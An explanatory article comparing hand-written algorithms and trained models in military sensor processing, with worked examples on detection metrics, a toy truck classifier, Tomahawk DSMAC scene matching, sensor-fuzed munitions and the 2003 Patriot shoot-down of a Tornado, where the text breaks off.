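# Hand-written algorithms and trained models in military sensor processing

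## What separates a hand-written sensor algorithm from a trained model

Sensor processing turns raw measurements from radar, sonar, infrared sensors or cameras into detections, identifications or positions. Warships, air-defence batteries, reconnaissance aircraft and guided missiles depend on it because their sensors produce far more data, and noisier data, than a person could read directly. For decades, engineers wrote the decision rules by hand, choosing what to measure in a signal, what value counted as a sign of a target, and what the computer should do next. Many newer systems instead use a trained model, usually a neural network, which gets its decision rule from an optimisation procedure run on thousands of examples.

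Militaries use both hand-written algorithms and trained models. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon policy officials, write in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that autonomy in weapons often relies on older AI approaches or on computer vision models.

### From measurement to decision

A radar watching a valley sends out pulses and records the echoes. The resulting measurement is a grid of numbers, roughly one for each combination of distance and direction. In the next step, detection, the computer determines whether the echo in each cell comes from an object or only from noise and clutter, meaning unwanted returns from ground, sea, buildings or weather. Classification assigns the object to a type, such as truck or tank. When a computer does this for military purposes, engineers call it automatic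 target recognition. Tracking links detections from successive moments into a path and estimates the object's position and speed.

Engineers can use a trained model at one of these steps and a hand-written algorithm at the next. *Deep Learning-based Techniques for Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025), a review of radio systems that both sense and communicate, lists much the same sequence for traditional radar and reports that trained networks are already used to detect targets, estimate their parameters and classify them. So whether a radar counts as AI may depend on which step is meant.

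Training can also blur the distinction between detection and classification. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a detector that treats each target type as a class and the clutter background as another. The network produces a probability for each class, and the program picks the most probable one. If the target type doesn't matter, the only classes are target and clutter, and detection becomes a two-class classification problem.

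Judging any of this requires counts. Suppose a system examines 10,000 patches of ground, and 100 of them really hold a vehicle:

| | Vehicle present | No vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| System reports a vehicle | 90 | 198 |
| System reports nothing | 10 | 9,702 |

The detection probability, which machine-learning texts call recall, is the share of real targets that the system reports (90 out of 100, or 90%). The false alarm rate is the share of empty patches on which it reports a target (198 out of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of its reports that are correct (90 out of 288, or 31%). More than two thirds of the reports are wrong, even though the false alarm rate is only 2%, because empty patches outnumber vehicles by 99 to 1.

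Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97.9% here, but a program that never reported anything would score 99%. For this reason, Google's course for developers warns against using accuracy when one class is rare, as targets usually are in military sensing.

Most detectors compute a score for each patch and report a target when the score passes a threshold. According to course notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, this threshold is a choice, and lowering it raises both the detection probability and the false alarm rate. A manufacturer's detection probability means very little without the false alarm rate, because any detector can reach 100% detection by reporting a target everywhere.

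### Allen's two categories

The Pentagon's terms for this divide come from DARPA, its advanced research agency. John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's information office, set them out in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the first wave, called "handcrafted knowledge", experts wrote what they knew about a subject as rules, and in the second, engineers fitted statistical models to data. DARPA (2018) traced its work on the first wave to the 1960s and on the second to the 1990s.

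Gregory Allen, then chief of strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adopted the two categories in *Understanding AI Technology* (2020), a guide for officers and managers without technical training. He distinguishes them by where the knowledge comes from. Programmers and subject experts build a handcrafted system as a long series of rules of the form "if given x input, then provide y output". His examples are tax software and Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In machine learning, people supply examples and an algorithm, and running the algorithm on the examples produces the rules.

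Allen also counts some very old military equipment as AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy applies the term to any machine that can do work that ordinarily requires human intelligence, a definition broad enough to include aircraft autopilots, missile guidance and electromagnetic signal processing. Allen classes all three as feedback control systems, a subgroup of handcrafted knowledge in which human-written rules compute an output from sensor measurements. He calls them "high-performing, extremely reliable" and says the Pentagon and its partners have built thousands of them over eight decades.

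Other writers classify the same equipment differently. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Explained*, Steve Blank of Stanford's Gordian Knot Center lists missile guidance, along with games and office software, as ordinary programming in contrast to AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) uses "AI" and "machine learning" as synonyms and describes conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based. Allen's practical advice applies under any of these definitions. He suggests that a programme manager ask whether a system uses machine learning and, if so, whether the training needs labelled data.

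His claim about reliability needs more care, since he gives no failure figures for it. Launchbury's history even seems to point the other way. In 2004 DARPA invited teams to drive self-driving cars 150 miles through the desert, and no car got further than eight miles. Their vision systems could not tell whether a dark shape ahead was a shadow or a rock. A year later five cars finished, and Launchbury credits machine learning and the probabilistic handling of information. (The teams also had another year to build and test, so this is a loose comparison.)

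Both men can be right, because guiding a missile and spotting rocks are different problems. An engineer can work out from physics how an echo weakens with distance or how an airframe turns when its fins move. No comparable theory describes how a rock looks in a photograph at every hour of the day. *Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger and Eldar, 2023), a monograph on signal processing, similarly attributes the success of training in computer vision partly to the scarcity of accurate statistical models of images. If that is right, training should help most where engineers cannot write down what the data should look like, and much less where a good formula already exists.

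### Formulas, templates and the numbers in them

The traditional core of signal processing consists of simple mathematical models that people design from knowledge of the physics and of the noise, according to Shlezinger, Whang and colleagues' article *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2020), which shares its title with a later monograph. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US policy group ARI, quotes a description of the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes". Parts of such systems surely look like that, but the description fits radar processing less well.

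The Kalman filter, a tracking method, is a standard example of a hand-written algorithm. Suppose the filter predicts from an aircraft's last known speed that it should now be 1,000 metres away, and the radar measures 1,030. The engineers trust the prediction to within about 10 metres and the radar to within about 20. The formula weights the two figures by the inverse squares of those errors, four to one in favour of the prediction, and puts the aircraft at 1,006 metres. The calculation contains no "if", but it is still hand-written because a person chose the model of motion, the two error figures and the weighting, and can explain those choices.

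Shlezinger and colleagues express the difference mathematically. Let f be a decision rule, x a measurement, s the truth, and l a penalty for getting s wrong. Everybody wants an f with a low average penalty over all the cases that the system will meet in use. The designer of a hand-written method assumes a probability distribution linking x and s, for instance "the signal plus bell-shaped noise of this strength", and derives a rule that does well under it. The trainer assumes no such distribution. Having n examples with known answers, the trainer searches for the rule that minimises

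L(f) = (1/n) × [ l(f, x₁, s₁) + l(f, x₂, s₂) + … + l(f, xₙ, sₙ) ].

Both a hand-written algorithm and a trained model can fail when conditions differ from those they were built for. An engineer can look up the assumptions behind a hand-written formula. A trained model relies on its training examples resembling the cases it will later process, which is harder to check because the data set may hold a million images.

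The form of a rule doesn't show whether it was hand-written or trained. For example, a decision tree is a set of nested if-then conditions, which an engineer can write by hand or an optimiser can fit to data. Shlezinger and Eldar list decision trees alongside weighted sums and neural networks as types of rule whose parameters a person or a program has to set.

The word "deterministic" doesn't separate the two either. In a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider (*Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*), Horowitz uses it for both the automatic ship guns of the 1980s and an image classifier trained on pictures of Russian tanks. This is reasonable, because a network whose weights no longer change will normally give the same output for the same input. ARI rightly stresses a different property of the older systems, which is that engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output.

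The use of data does not separate the two either. Designers of hand-written methods often use data to estimate a few parameters, such as the strength of the noise. Template matching, in which a program compares an image with stored reference images and chooses the best fit, requires recorded or simulated pictures of the targets. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, that the weights of a simple trained classifier can be read as a kind of template for each class, with the arithmetic measuring how similar the input is to each. An engineer who averages twenty radar images of a tank, and an optimiser that adjusts a grid of weights until tanks score high and trucks low, may end up with grids that work in the same way. The difference is that the engineer can explain where each number came from, while the only justification for the optimiser's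 numbers is the error count they produce.

A hand-written algorithm is a procedure whose features, thresholds and decision rule engineers chose for reasons they can give, whereas a trained model gets its decision rule from optimisation on example data. To tell them apart, it is useful to ask which quantities in a system a person fixed for a stated reason and which an optimiser set. The number of these quantities matters in practice, because a person can justify ten of them one by one but not ten million.

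Many systems fall in between. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (2026) surveys ways to detect radar signals in a radio band that the US Navy shares with commercial users, and sorts them into four families: classical signal processing, hand-made features with a trained classifier, end-to-end deep learning, and hybrids. A hybrid might keep a tracking filter's equations of motion and take one quantity in them from a neural network. Shlezinger and colleagues call a complete separation of the literature into two camps "subjective and debatable", which seems fair, though it is usually possible to say whether a single quantity in a single system comes from a hand-written rule or from training.

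### Trucks and cars, worked both ways

For example, a program might have to sort trucks from cars in a radar image of a road, where each vehicle shows up as a bright patch. The program measures each patch's length in metres and its brightness on a scale from 0 to 10.

An engineer might write a rule that labels an object a truck if it is longer than 6 metres, or if it is longer than 5 metres and its radar brightness is above 7. Few cars exceed 5 metres, and the radar can overstate length by about half a metre, so 6 metres is a safe threshold. Between 5 and 6 metres, length alone cannot separate cars from trucks, so the rule also uses brightness, because the flat steel sides of a cargo body reflect strongly. If the rule keeps labelling large vans as trucks, the engineer knows which number to check. However, the engineer does not know whether 7 is the best brightness threshold or whether 6.4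 would have been better.

The other way is to collect, say, 1,000 patches, have somebody label each as truck or car, and fit a classifier. The simplest common one is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin teach with film reviews; the arithmetic is the same for vehicles. First comes scaling, so that metres and brightness points have comparable ranges. If the average length in the data is 6 metres and the typical spread 2, then x₁ = (length − 6)/2. If the average brightness is 5 and the spread again 2, then x₂ = (brightness − 5)/2. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability p that the vehicle is a truck:

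z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training starts with all three numbers at zero, so p is 0.5 for every vehicle. The first example is a truck 9 metres long with brightness 6, which gives x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5. The loss, or penalty for the error, is −ln p for a truck and −ln(1 − p) for a car. For this truck it is 0.69, and it would fall to zero if p rose to 1.

The update rule moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Write y = 1 for a truck and y = 0 for a car, and the step is

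new weight = old weight − 0.1 × (p − y) × feature.

The 0.1 is the learning rate, and b is updated as if its feature were 1. Since p − y = −0.5, the new values are w₁ = 0.075, w₂ = 0.025 and b = 0.05. For the same truck, p is now 0.54 and the loss is 0.61. This update is one step of gradient descent, the procedure used in nearly all modern training.

The next example happens to be a short, bright car, 4.4 metres long with a brightness of 7. The same rule raises the weight on length to 0.115 and lowers the weight on brightness below zero, to −0.025. The negative weight comes from this one bright car, not from anyone's judgement that bright vehicles are less likely to be trucks. Over thousands of steps, such accidents largely average out if the examples are varied.

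Suppose training ends with w₁ = 3, w₂ = 0.5 and b = 0. At average brightness the classifier then switches from car to truck at 6 metres, just like the engineer's rule. It also makes a trade-off the engineer never considered, by counting a patch 3 points brighter than average as a truck from 5.5 metres. That could well be an improvement, but the only justification for the 0.5 is that it gave a low loss on these 1,000 patches. If most of the trucks had passed on a wet day, and wet vehicles looked brighter, the weight on brightness would have grown for a reason unrelated to trucks. A cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not the object itself is called a shortcut.

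A small trained model, such as one with two weights, can be as readable as a hand-written algorithm. Allen makes the same observation about decision trees, and says that outputs are hard to explain mainly when they come from neural networks.

### What a convolutional network adds

In both versions a person chose length and brightness as the features to measure. A neural network can work without that choice, taking the pixels themselves as input. It passes them through layers, each made of many small weighted sums like the one above, followed by a simple nonlinear function such as the squeezing function. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Launchbury speaks of perhaps twenty layers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them 50,000 or 100,000 times. Each adjustment works backward through the layers, changing each weight according to how much it contributed to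 the error.

An ordinary layer handles images inefficiently because each unit has a separate weight for every pixel. A single unit needs 10,000 weights for a 100-by-100 image, and what training establishes about a truck in the left half does not carry over to the right half. A convolutional network instead slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. If the filter is 5 by 5, the program computes the weighted sum of the 25 pixels under it at each position, which produces a new image that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. One filter may respond to vertical edges and another to bright spots. Filters in the next layer run over these new images and respond to combinations, such as an edge beside a row of spots. After several layers, the combinations can be as large as a wheel or a gun barrel. Training sets the weights in all the filters.

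Shlezinger and colleagues mention convolutional layers as a way to build human knowledge into a network when its inputs have spatial patterns. A designer who chooses these layers assumes that a truck is still a truck wherever it appears in the frame. A trained model can therefore include choices that a person made by hand, for a reason.

A trained model can learn what distinguishes a truck without anyone specifying it in advance, but its intermediate features have no names. An engineer can print out all the weights of a network and still not know whether it responds to the truck's outline or to the road beneath it. The training result isn't unique, either. For logistic regression, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent will approach it from any start. Jurafsky and Martin note that the loss of a multi-layer network has no such guarantee, so two runs on the same images, from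 different random starts, can end in different networks. In 2017, Launchbury summarized such systems as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". The statistics have improved a great deal since, but a good average still doesn't explain any single answer.

### What people still choose in a trained system

Allen writes that machine-learning systems largely program themselves, but that people still choose the algorithms and data sets, format the data, set the learning parameters and troubleshoot. In a trained sensor system, those decisions determine much of what thresholds determine in a hand-written one.

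Allen passes on a rule of thumb that a trained model needs at least 5,000 labelled examples per category for decent performance, and he insists that the examples match operational conditions very closely. He expects a classifier trained only on desert images of vehicles to do worse on the same vehicles in grassland, a city or the arctic. Somebody decided, perhaps without noticing, which conditions to leave out of the training data.

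Labelling also requires judgement. Whoever labels the 1,000 patches must decide, for example, whether a pick-up with a canvas cover is a truck, and the model is trained as if that decision were correct. In *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) told a Senate subcommittee as DARPA's deputy director that writing rules by hand is costly and slow, but also that collecting, labelling and vetting training data is "prohibitively costly and time-consuming". Training replaces the work of writing rules with the work of preparing examples, and it is far from obvious that this always lowers the cost.

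The raw echo usually goes through preprocessing before it reaches the network, such as scaling (as in the toy example), filtering out noise, and cutting the image into patches around possible objects. Much of this is classical signal processing. The designer also picks the architecture, meaning the number and type of layers, and settings such as the learning rate, which makes the training steps overshoot if it is too high and slows training if it is too low. Designers often choose these settings because they worked before. When Allen wrote, methods for proving software correct were not available for trained systems, so confidence in all these choices has to come mostly from testing.

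The final step is to set the threshold for acting. The toy classifier outputs a probability, and its training doesn't require anyone to act at 0.5. If the user demands 0.9 before the program reports a truck, the length cutoff for an object of average brightness rises from 6 metres to about 7.5. The program will then report fewer cars as trucks but miss more short trucks. Radar engineers have long had a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically to hold the false alarm rate steady, but someone still has to choose the rate. Google's course advises setting the threshold according to the consequences of each kind of mistake. On a surveillance display, where an analyst checks every report, 0.3 might be enough. For a seeker, the part of a munition that finds or follows its target, a commander might want 0.99. The commander would have to choose that figure without help from the training data,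 which contain no information about what happens after the report.

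## Guided munitions with hand-written recognition

The designers of a hand-written recogniser can sometimes calculate its error rate before the weapon is launched. A well-documented case is the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which compares pictures from a camera in the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile with a stored map of the ground. Irani and Christ explained how it worked in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994). Both were engineers at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University, which helped to develop DSMAC, and they acknowledged where their own forecasts had been wrong.

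DSMAC helps a Tomahawk missile navigate by recognising places. The missile steers by an inertial system, which estimates position from the missile's own measured motion, and small errors build up over a flight of several hundred miles. TERCOM corrects these errors along the way by comparing the height profile of the terrain below with stored heights, and DSMAC makes finer corrections closer to the target. Froggett (1992), a former deputy manager of the Navy's ship-launched cruise missile programme, wrote that the missile "flies to a point in space and blows up". It never identifies the building at the end of its route.

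Map matching is older than the Tomahawk. In the 1950s APL worked on a radar version for the Triton missile, which never entered service. According to Hatch, Luber and Walker, in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, that work produced a forerunner of the Kalman filter, because engineers had to combine the map matcher's fixes with a drifting inertial estimate. The Tomahawk also has to combine map-matching fixes with an inertial estimate that drifts.

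### From photograph to black-and-white map

Preparation starts with a reconnaissance photograph, usually weeks or months before the flight. An analyst looks for a scene with suitable features, and software converts the photograph, typically taken at an angle, into a view from directly overhead.

The software then averages neighbouring pixels to make a coarser picture. This saves computing time, because the work of matching grows with the fourth power of the resolution. Halving the number of pixels along each side leaves a quarter as many pixels to compare at a quarter as many positions, which is a sixteenth of the work. Fine detail also rarely helps with matching. Irani and Christ explain that exact shapes and local contrasts change between the time of the photograph and the flight, whereas the pattern of features across the whole scene is more durable.

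Next, a filter subtracts from each pixel the average brightness of its surroundings. The pixel becomes white if the result is positive and black if it is negative. Suppose a roof has a brightness of 140 in the photograph and its surroundings average 100. The difference is +40, so the roof becomes white. On a dull afternoon, the missile's camera might record 70 for the roof and 50 for the surroundings. The difference is now +20, so the roof is still white. The subtraction removes the change in overall brightness, and the conversion to black and white removes the change in contrast. However, a pixel barely brighter than its surroundings counts as much as one that is far brighter, even though a little noise can turn it black.

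Near the mapped area, the missile's camera takes a series of short-exposure pictures, called frames, using a strobe light at night. The onboard computer puts each frame through the same averaging, filtering and conversion. It then lays the small black-and-white frame over the larger map at every possible position and counts the pixels that match. The position with the highest count is the best candidate for where the missile was when it took the picture.

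A theoretical argument supports counting agreements. Wessely (1976), in *Image Correlation*, written for the research organisation RAND, treated map matching as a statistical decision problem. The ideal rule picks the position with the largest likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed picture if the position is right divided by its probability if the position is wrong. Computing this ratio exactly requires the joint probability distribution of all the pixels, which is impractical to obtain, so Wessely examined simpler scores that approximate the ratio.

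For black-and-white pictures the simple count can even be the ideal rule, if the assumptions are strong enough. Suppose that every pixel agrees with the map with probability q at the right position and 0.5 at a wrong one, independently of its neighbours. If m of the N pixels agree, the likelihood ratio is

(2q)^m × (2 − 2q)^(N − m).

Whenever q is above 0.5, this number rises with m, so the position with the most agreeing pixels also has the highest likelihood ratio. In practice, q varies from pixel to pixel, but a plain count weights every pixel equally. If planners knew each pixel's q, the ideal rule would weight its agreement by ln(q / (1 − q)), so that more reliable pixels counted for more.

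### How a wrong position can win

At a wrong position, about half of the pixels agree by chance. In a hypothetical frame with 1,000 independent pixels, the share that agrees has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Any single wrong position therefore has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 54% agreement.

A map contains many wrong positions, and some will match well by chance. If there are 10,000 of them, the best-matching one will on average lie about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean of 50%, with roughly 56% of its pixels agreeing. The true position therefore has to exceed 56%. If 65% of its pixels agree, it will practically always have the highest count. If changes on the ground have cut that to 55%, it will have the highest count only about a quarter of the time, and otherwise a wrong position will. RAND called such a gross error a "false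 lock".

Both operational versions of DSMAC deal with this by using several frames. The inertial system drifts over hours, but it measures very accurately how far the missile moves between frames. So if the best match for the first frame is correct, the computer can work out where the next two should match.

The older version, Block II, finds the best position for each of three consecutive frames and checks whether at least two of them fit the missile's known motion. If they do, it uses the position from the frame with the highest count. Otherwise, it makes no update. With 10,000 possible positions, two random wrong answers will fit together only about once in 10,000 tries. Without an update, the missile continues on its inertial estimate, which is much better than steering by a false position, though Froggett says it may lose some accuracy at the target.

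Block IIA, which APL engineers including Irani invented, combines the frames before choosing a position. Each frame produces a table of counts, one for every position on the map. The computer shifts each table by the distance the missile has travelled since the first frame, then sums them. The shift lines up the counts for the true position before it has been identified, while counts that are high by chance at wrong positions are mostly added to ordinary ones. With k frames, the spread of the averaged counts shrinks by a factor of √k, so with three frames the highest count at a wrong position drops from about 56% to 53.5%.

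Under the same simplified assumptions, the chance of finding the true position works out as follows:

| Pixels agreeing at the true position | One frame | Vote of three frames | Three frames added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 58% | 88% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 55% | 25% | 16% | 94% |
| 53% | 3% | under 1% | 30% |

In the 55% row, voting finds the true position less often than a single frame does, but it gives no update in nearly all the cases where a single frame would give a false position. Adding finds the true position in most cases from the same pictures, because it also uses the near matches that voting discards when it keeps only the best match from each frame. With sixteen frames, adding would find even a 53% match almost every time. This method lets Block IIA locate the missile from frames that, in Irani and Christ's description, individually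 show no detectable match.

The versions also differ in their filtering and detection rules. When engineers designed DSMAC in the late 1970s, analogue electronics were the only practical option for early processing, and the Block II filter worked essentially along one dimension of the picture. Block IIA filters digitally along two dimensions. For Block II, planners must also set a minimum count before launch. Its computer stores counts above this threshold in a fixed-size memory and loses any that arrive after the memory is full, so the threshold can be too low as well as too high. Block IIA instead adapts its detection rule to the data.

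This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent from frame to frame. If two housing estates on the map have the same street plan, the wrong one will score well in every frame, always at the same distance from the right one. Adding frames then raises the false peak along with the true one.

### Forecasting reliability before launch

An early TERCOM trial showed how much depends on that assumption. For a test route in New England, the contractor used a few terrain statistics, chiefly roughness, to predict how often the system would pick the wrong position on each map. For the first map, it predicted a four-in-a-million chance of failure. William Spohn of APL instead simulated flights across the map itself along many possible paths. Some of the height profiles resembled one another, and he put the chance of failure at about 50%. The first fix over that map, on 14 April 1973, was wrong.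 Hatch and colleagues report that an aircraft carrying the equipment flew over it fifteen times in the next year and a half, and seven of the fixes were incorrect.

Both forecasts came from hand-written models of the same algorithm. The contractor's model treated the terrain as random ground of a certain roughness, where close repetitions are extremely rare, but this piece of New England had them. A forecast based on the algorithm's arithmetic can be wrong by a factor of 100,000 if the description of the scene is poor.

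*Image Correlation* (Bailey, Blackwell et al., 1976), the companion volume to Wessely's, showed how to calculate an approximate lower bound on the probability of a correct match, and computer simulations largely confirmed its formulas. *Performance considerations for image matching systems* (Ratkovic, 1979) set out rules for dealing with problems through preprocessing, the choice of algorithm and the choice of scene. Few recognition systems allow a choice of scene, but Tomahawk planners can often route the missile over a different place if the probability of a correct match is too low at the first.

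The software that forecasts DSMAC's reliability makes two main estimates. First, it compares frame-sized pieces of the map with one another, making between a million and ten billion comparisons in all, to estimate how high the wrong positions are likely to score. Second, it estimates the probability that each pixel will have the same colour in flight as on the map, and averages these probabilities to get the expected agreement at the true position. Separate models estimate how much agreement the missile will lose to camera noise, errors in viewing geometry, shadows and foliage. An analyst measures the relevant features in the photograph, and the software displays the predicted reliability as colours over the scene. The analyst can then adjust the conditions under which the missile may use the map.

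APL later checked these models against recorded flights, including a 1991 series that yielded nearly 10,000 frames. To test the geometry model, the engineers made small changes to each frame's position, rotation and scale until it matched the reconnaissance picture as closely as possible. They took the increase in agreement as the loss caused by geometric errors. In one scene, the model had predicted an average loss of 2%, but the measured loss was 8%.

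In the simplified example above, a true position with 60% agreement beats all 10,000 wrong ones in about 99% of single frames, but one with 54% agreement does so in only about 10%. The actual forecasts were not that far off, because the noise model seems to have overstated the loss from noise, which happened to offset much of the difference. An engineer who fitted a less noisy camera and lowered only the predicted noise loss would have got an overly optimistic forecast.

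The predicted pixel probabilities were also rough. Pixels with a higher predicted probability agreed with the map more often on average, but the spread was wide. Large areas of a test scene agreed in every frame, which the model almost never predicted. Other pixels never agreed, although the model could not produce a probability below 0.5. Noise alone would give agreement about half of the time, so a pixel that never agrees suggests a real change on the ground, which the model could not represent.

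Even so, the engineers could tell from the comparison which part of the forecast was wrong and in which direction, because every loss in the model had a physical cause that they could measure separately.

### Shadows, leaves and old maps

A shadow is often the darkest thing in an aerial photograph, but it moves during the day and vanishes at night or under high cloud. The standard forecasting model assumed that shadows contributed little to the contrast of a scene, and Irani and Christ concede that this assumption often does not hold. Christ wrote a program that let an analyst mark the shadows in a photograph, blend them into their surroundings and count how many black-and-white pixels changed. Irani and Christ call the blending "an inherently subjective process", so personal judgement affected both the choice of scene and the forecast.

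When shadows move from one side of the buildings to the other, they can lower the count and are also likely to shift the best-matching position. The missile would then accept a slightly displaced position instead of getting no update. Neither voting nor adding offers much protection, because the shadows shift the match in the same direction in every frame and the results still fit the missile's motion.

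Leaves cause a slower version of the problem. Irani and Christ show two photographs of an urban area with many trees, one taken with the trees in leaf and one after the leaves had fallen. So many pixels changed colour that a map made from the summer picture was unlikely to match reliably in winter. Large changes to features that planners had considered stable have the same effect. Planners therefore compare each map with a newer photograph at set intervals and replace the map if too much has changed.

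These are changes in conditions, like those that cause trouble for a classifier trained on desert images when it is used in a city. With DSMAC, however, a planner can list the likely causes for a particular scene, measure several of them, and restrict the map to a season or time of day. This takes a great deal of labour for every route. Froggett points out that the method suits a long-standing adversary whose territory analysts have studied for years, and that planners had months to prepare before the war with Iraq.

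### What the 1991 figures measure

The US first used the Tomahawk in combat in the 1991 Gulf War. Its ships and submarines launched 288 of the missiles, and 282 reached cruise flight, according to *Cruise Missiles* (1995), a review by the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

How many of the missiles hit their targets is disputed. In April 1991 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated 85%, and Froggett gave about the same figure the following January. Then the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf War Workhorses Suffer in Analysis* (1992) cited people with access to classified data, who said that slightly more than half had hit their targets. The Navy, which had called 85% of the missiles "successful", declined to say how many had hit and told the newspaper that a missile could be successful without striking its target.

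The most thorough analysis was a classified study by the Center for Naval Analyses and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which examined photographs of the damage after the war. GAO summarised the study in 1997. The public version of the summary omits the exact percentages, but about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit, and others landed well away from the aim point. Hits therefore can't have been much more than half of the missiles that the analysts could assess, even though they counted a missile that landed nearby as a hit if its fragments did minor damage to the target. The Joint Chiefs had counted even more generously, crediting Tomahawks with all the damage at their aim points even where other weapons had also attacked. The lower figure looks far more credible than the 85%.

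Neither figure measures DSMAC's performance alone. Navy officials believed that Iraqi gunners shot down some of the missiles, especially when several followed one another along the same route. Others could have gone astray earlier in the flight. The published figure that comes closest to measuring the last stage covers missiles with a single warhead and a programmed final dive. GAO calculated from the Center's data that more than 75% of those that reached the target area hit their aim point. This excludes any missile that never arrived because of a false or missing position update, so it may overstate the guidance's accuracy, but some of the missiles that arrived may have missed for reasons other than guidance.

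Map matching was also difficult in the war because flat, featureless desert offers few good scenes to match. In two raids on the Baghdad area in 1993, the same model of missile had success rates that GAO puts at 26 to 35 percent and 20 to 29 percent above the 1991 rate. In the second raid, an error in the planning software caused three of the 23 missiles to fly accurately to the wrong points. A scene matcher cannot catch such an error because it checks only where the missile is, not whether the destination is right.

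### Munitions that search for vehicles

Sensor-fuzed munitions recognise targets by much simpler criteria. The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, both in service since 2000, are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over an area where armoured vehicles are likely to be. Each submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground. A computer compares the sensor readings with criteria that engineers fixed in advance. Depending on the design, these may include whether an object is warmer than its surroundings and whether it is about the size and height of a vehicle. If the readings satisfy the criteria, the warhead fires without any further decision by a person.

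Each criterion has a physical reason and obvious exceptions. A running engine is hot, but so is a fire, and a large rock may have the right height but stay cool. Requiring several criteria at once reduces the false alarm rate but also lowers the detection probability. Suppose that a real vehicle passes each of three independent tests 90% of the time and other objects pass each of them 10% of the time. Requiring all three tests instead of one reduces the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.1% and the detection probability from 90% to 73%. The first version of one American submunition, for example, relied on infrared alone, and a later version added a laser sensor.

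The independence of the heat, size and height tests is doubtful for the objects that matter most. A lorry with a warm engine may pass all three, and so may a tank that another weapon has just disabled. A tank that has stood for hours with its engine off may fail the heat test. Heat, size and height do not show which army a vehicle belongs to, so the people who choose where and when to fire must determine this beforehand. To identify a particular type of vehicle, a computer needs richer data and a more detailed comparison, as in template matching on radar images or the trained seekers in some recent drones.

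Forecasting performance is harder for these munitions than for the Tomahawk. DSMAC planners have a photograph of the scene the missile will cross, but nobody has an image of the particular tank in its field at that morning's temperature, so developers have to rely more on firing trials. In 1993, only nine of 42 pre-production submunitions of SADARM, an American design of the same type, hit their targets. After the developers made changes, 11 of 13 did. The improvement is surely real, but 13 shots are compatible with a true hit rate between about 55% and 98%. The totals also don't separate recognition errors from mechanical failures or poor aim.

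## Friendly aircraft misidentified by Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Like the submunitions that detect warm, vehicle-sized objects, Patriot classified targets by criteria that engineers had fixed in advance. Unlike the submunitions, Patriot had soldiers at a screen who could intervene before a missile hit the wrong target.

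A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The computer calculates each object's altitude, speed and trajectory, uses them to tell aircraft from various types of missile, and shows the result as a symbol on the screen, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches missiles unless an operator stops it.

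The battery also uses a radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a coded query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

### A descending Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado accident is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, the Tornado was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait. The crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. When they began their descent, the aircraft's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions. The Patriot battery's screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery.

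The board called the criteria "very broad", because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world's anti-radiation missiles approach at speeds from 250 to 1,000 metres per second, depending on type. A rule that has to catch them all will also accept a jet descending at 260. If the enemy's only type never flies slower than 600, a lower limit of 600 would exclude the jet and still catch every enemy missile. Using several measurements doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the measurements that Patriot analysed. If one missile type flies slowly on a shallow path and another flies fast on a steep one, separate limits on speed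 and angle that are wide enough for both will also accept a slow object on a steep path, which matches neither type.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for the classification. The battery queried the Tornado in Mode 4 and got no answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The board also counted the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although a power failure affecting the whole IFF set would have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

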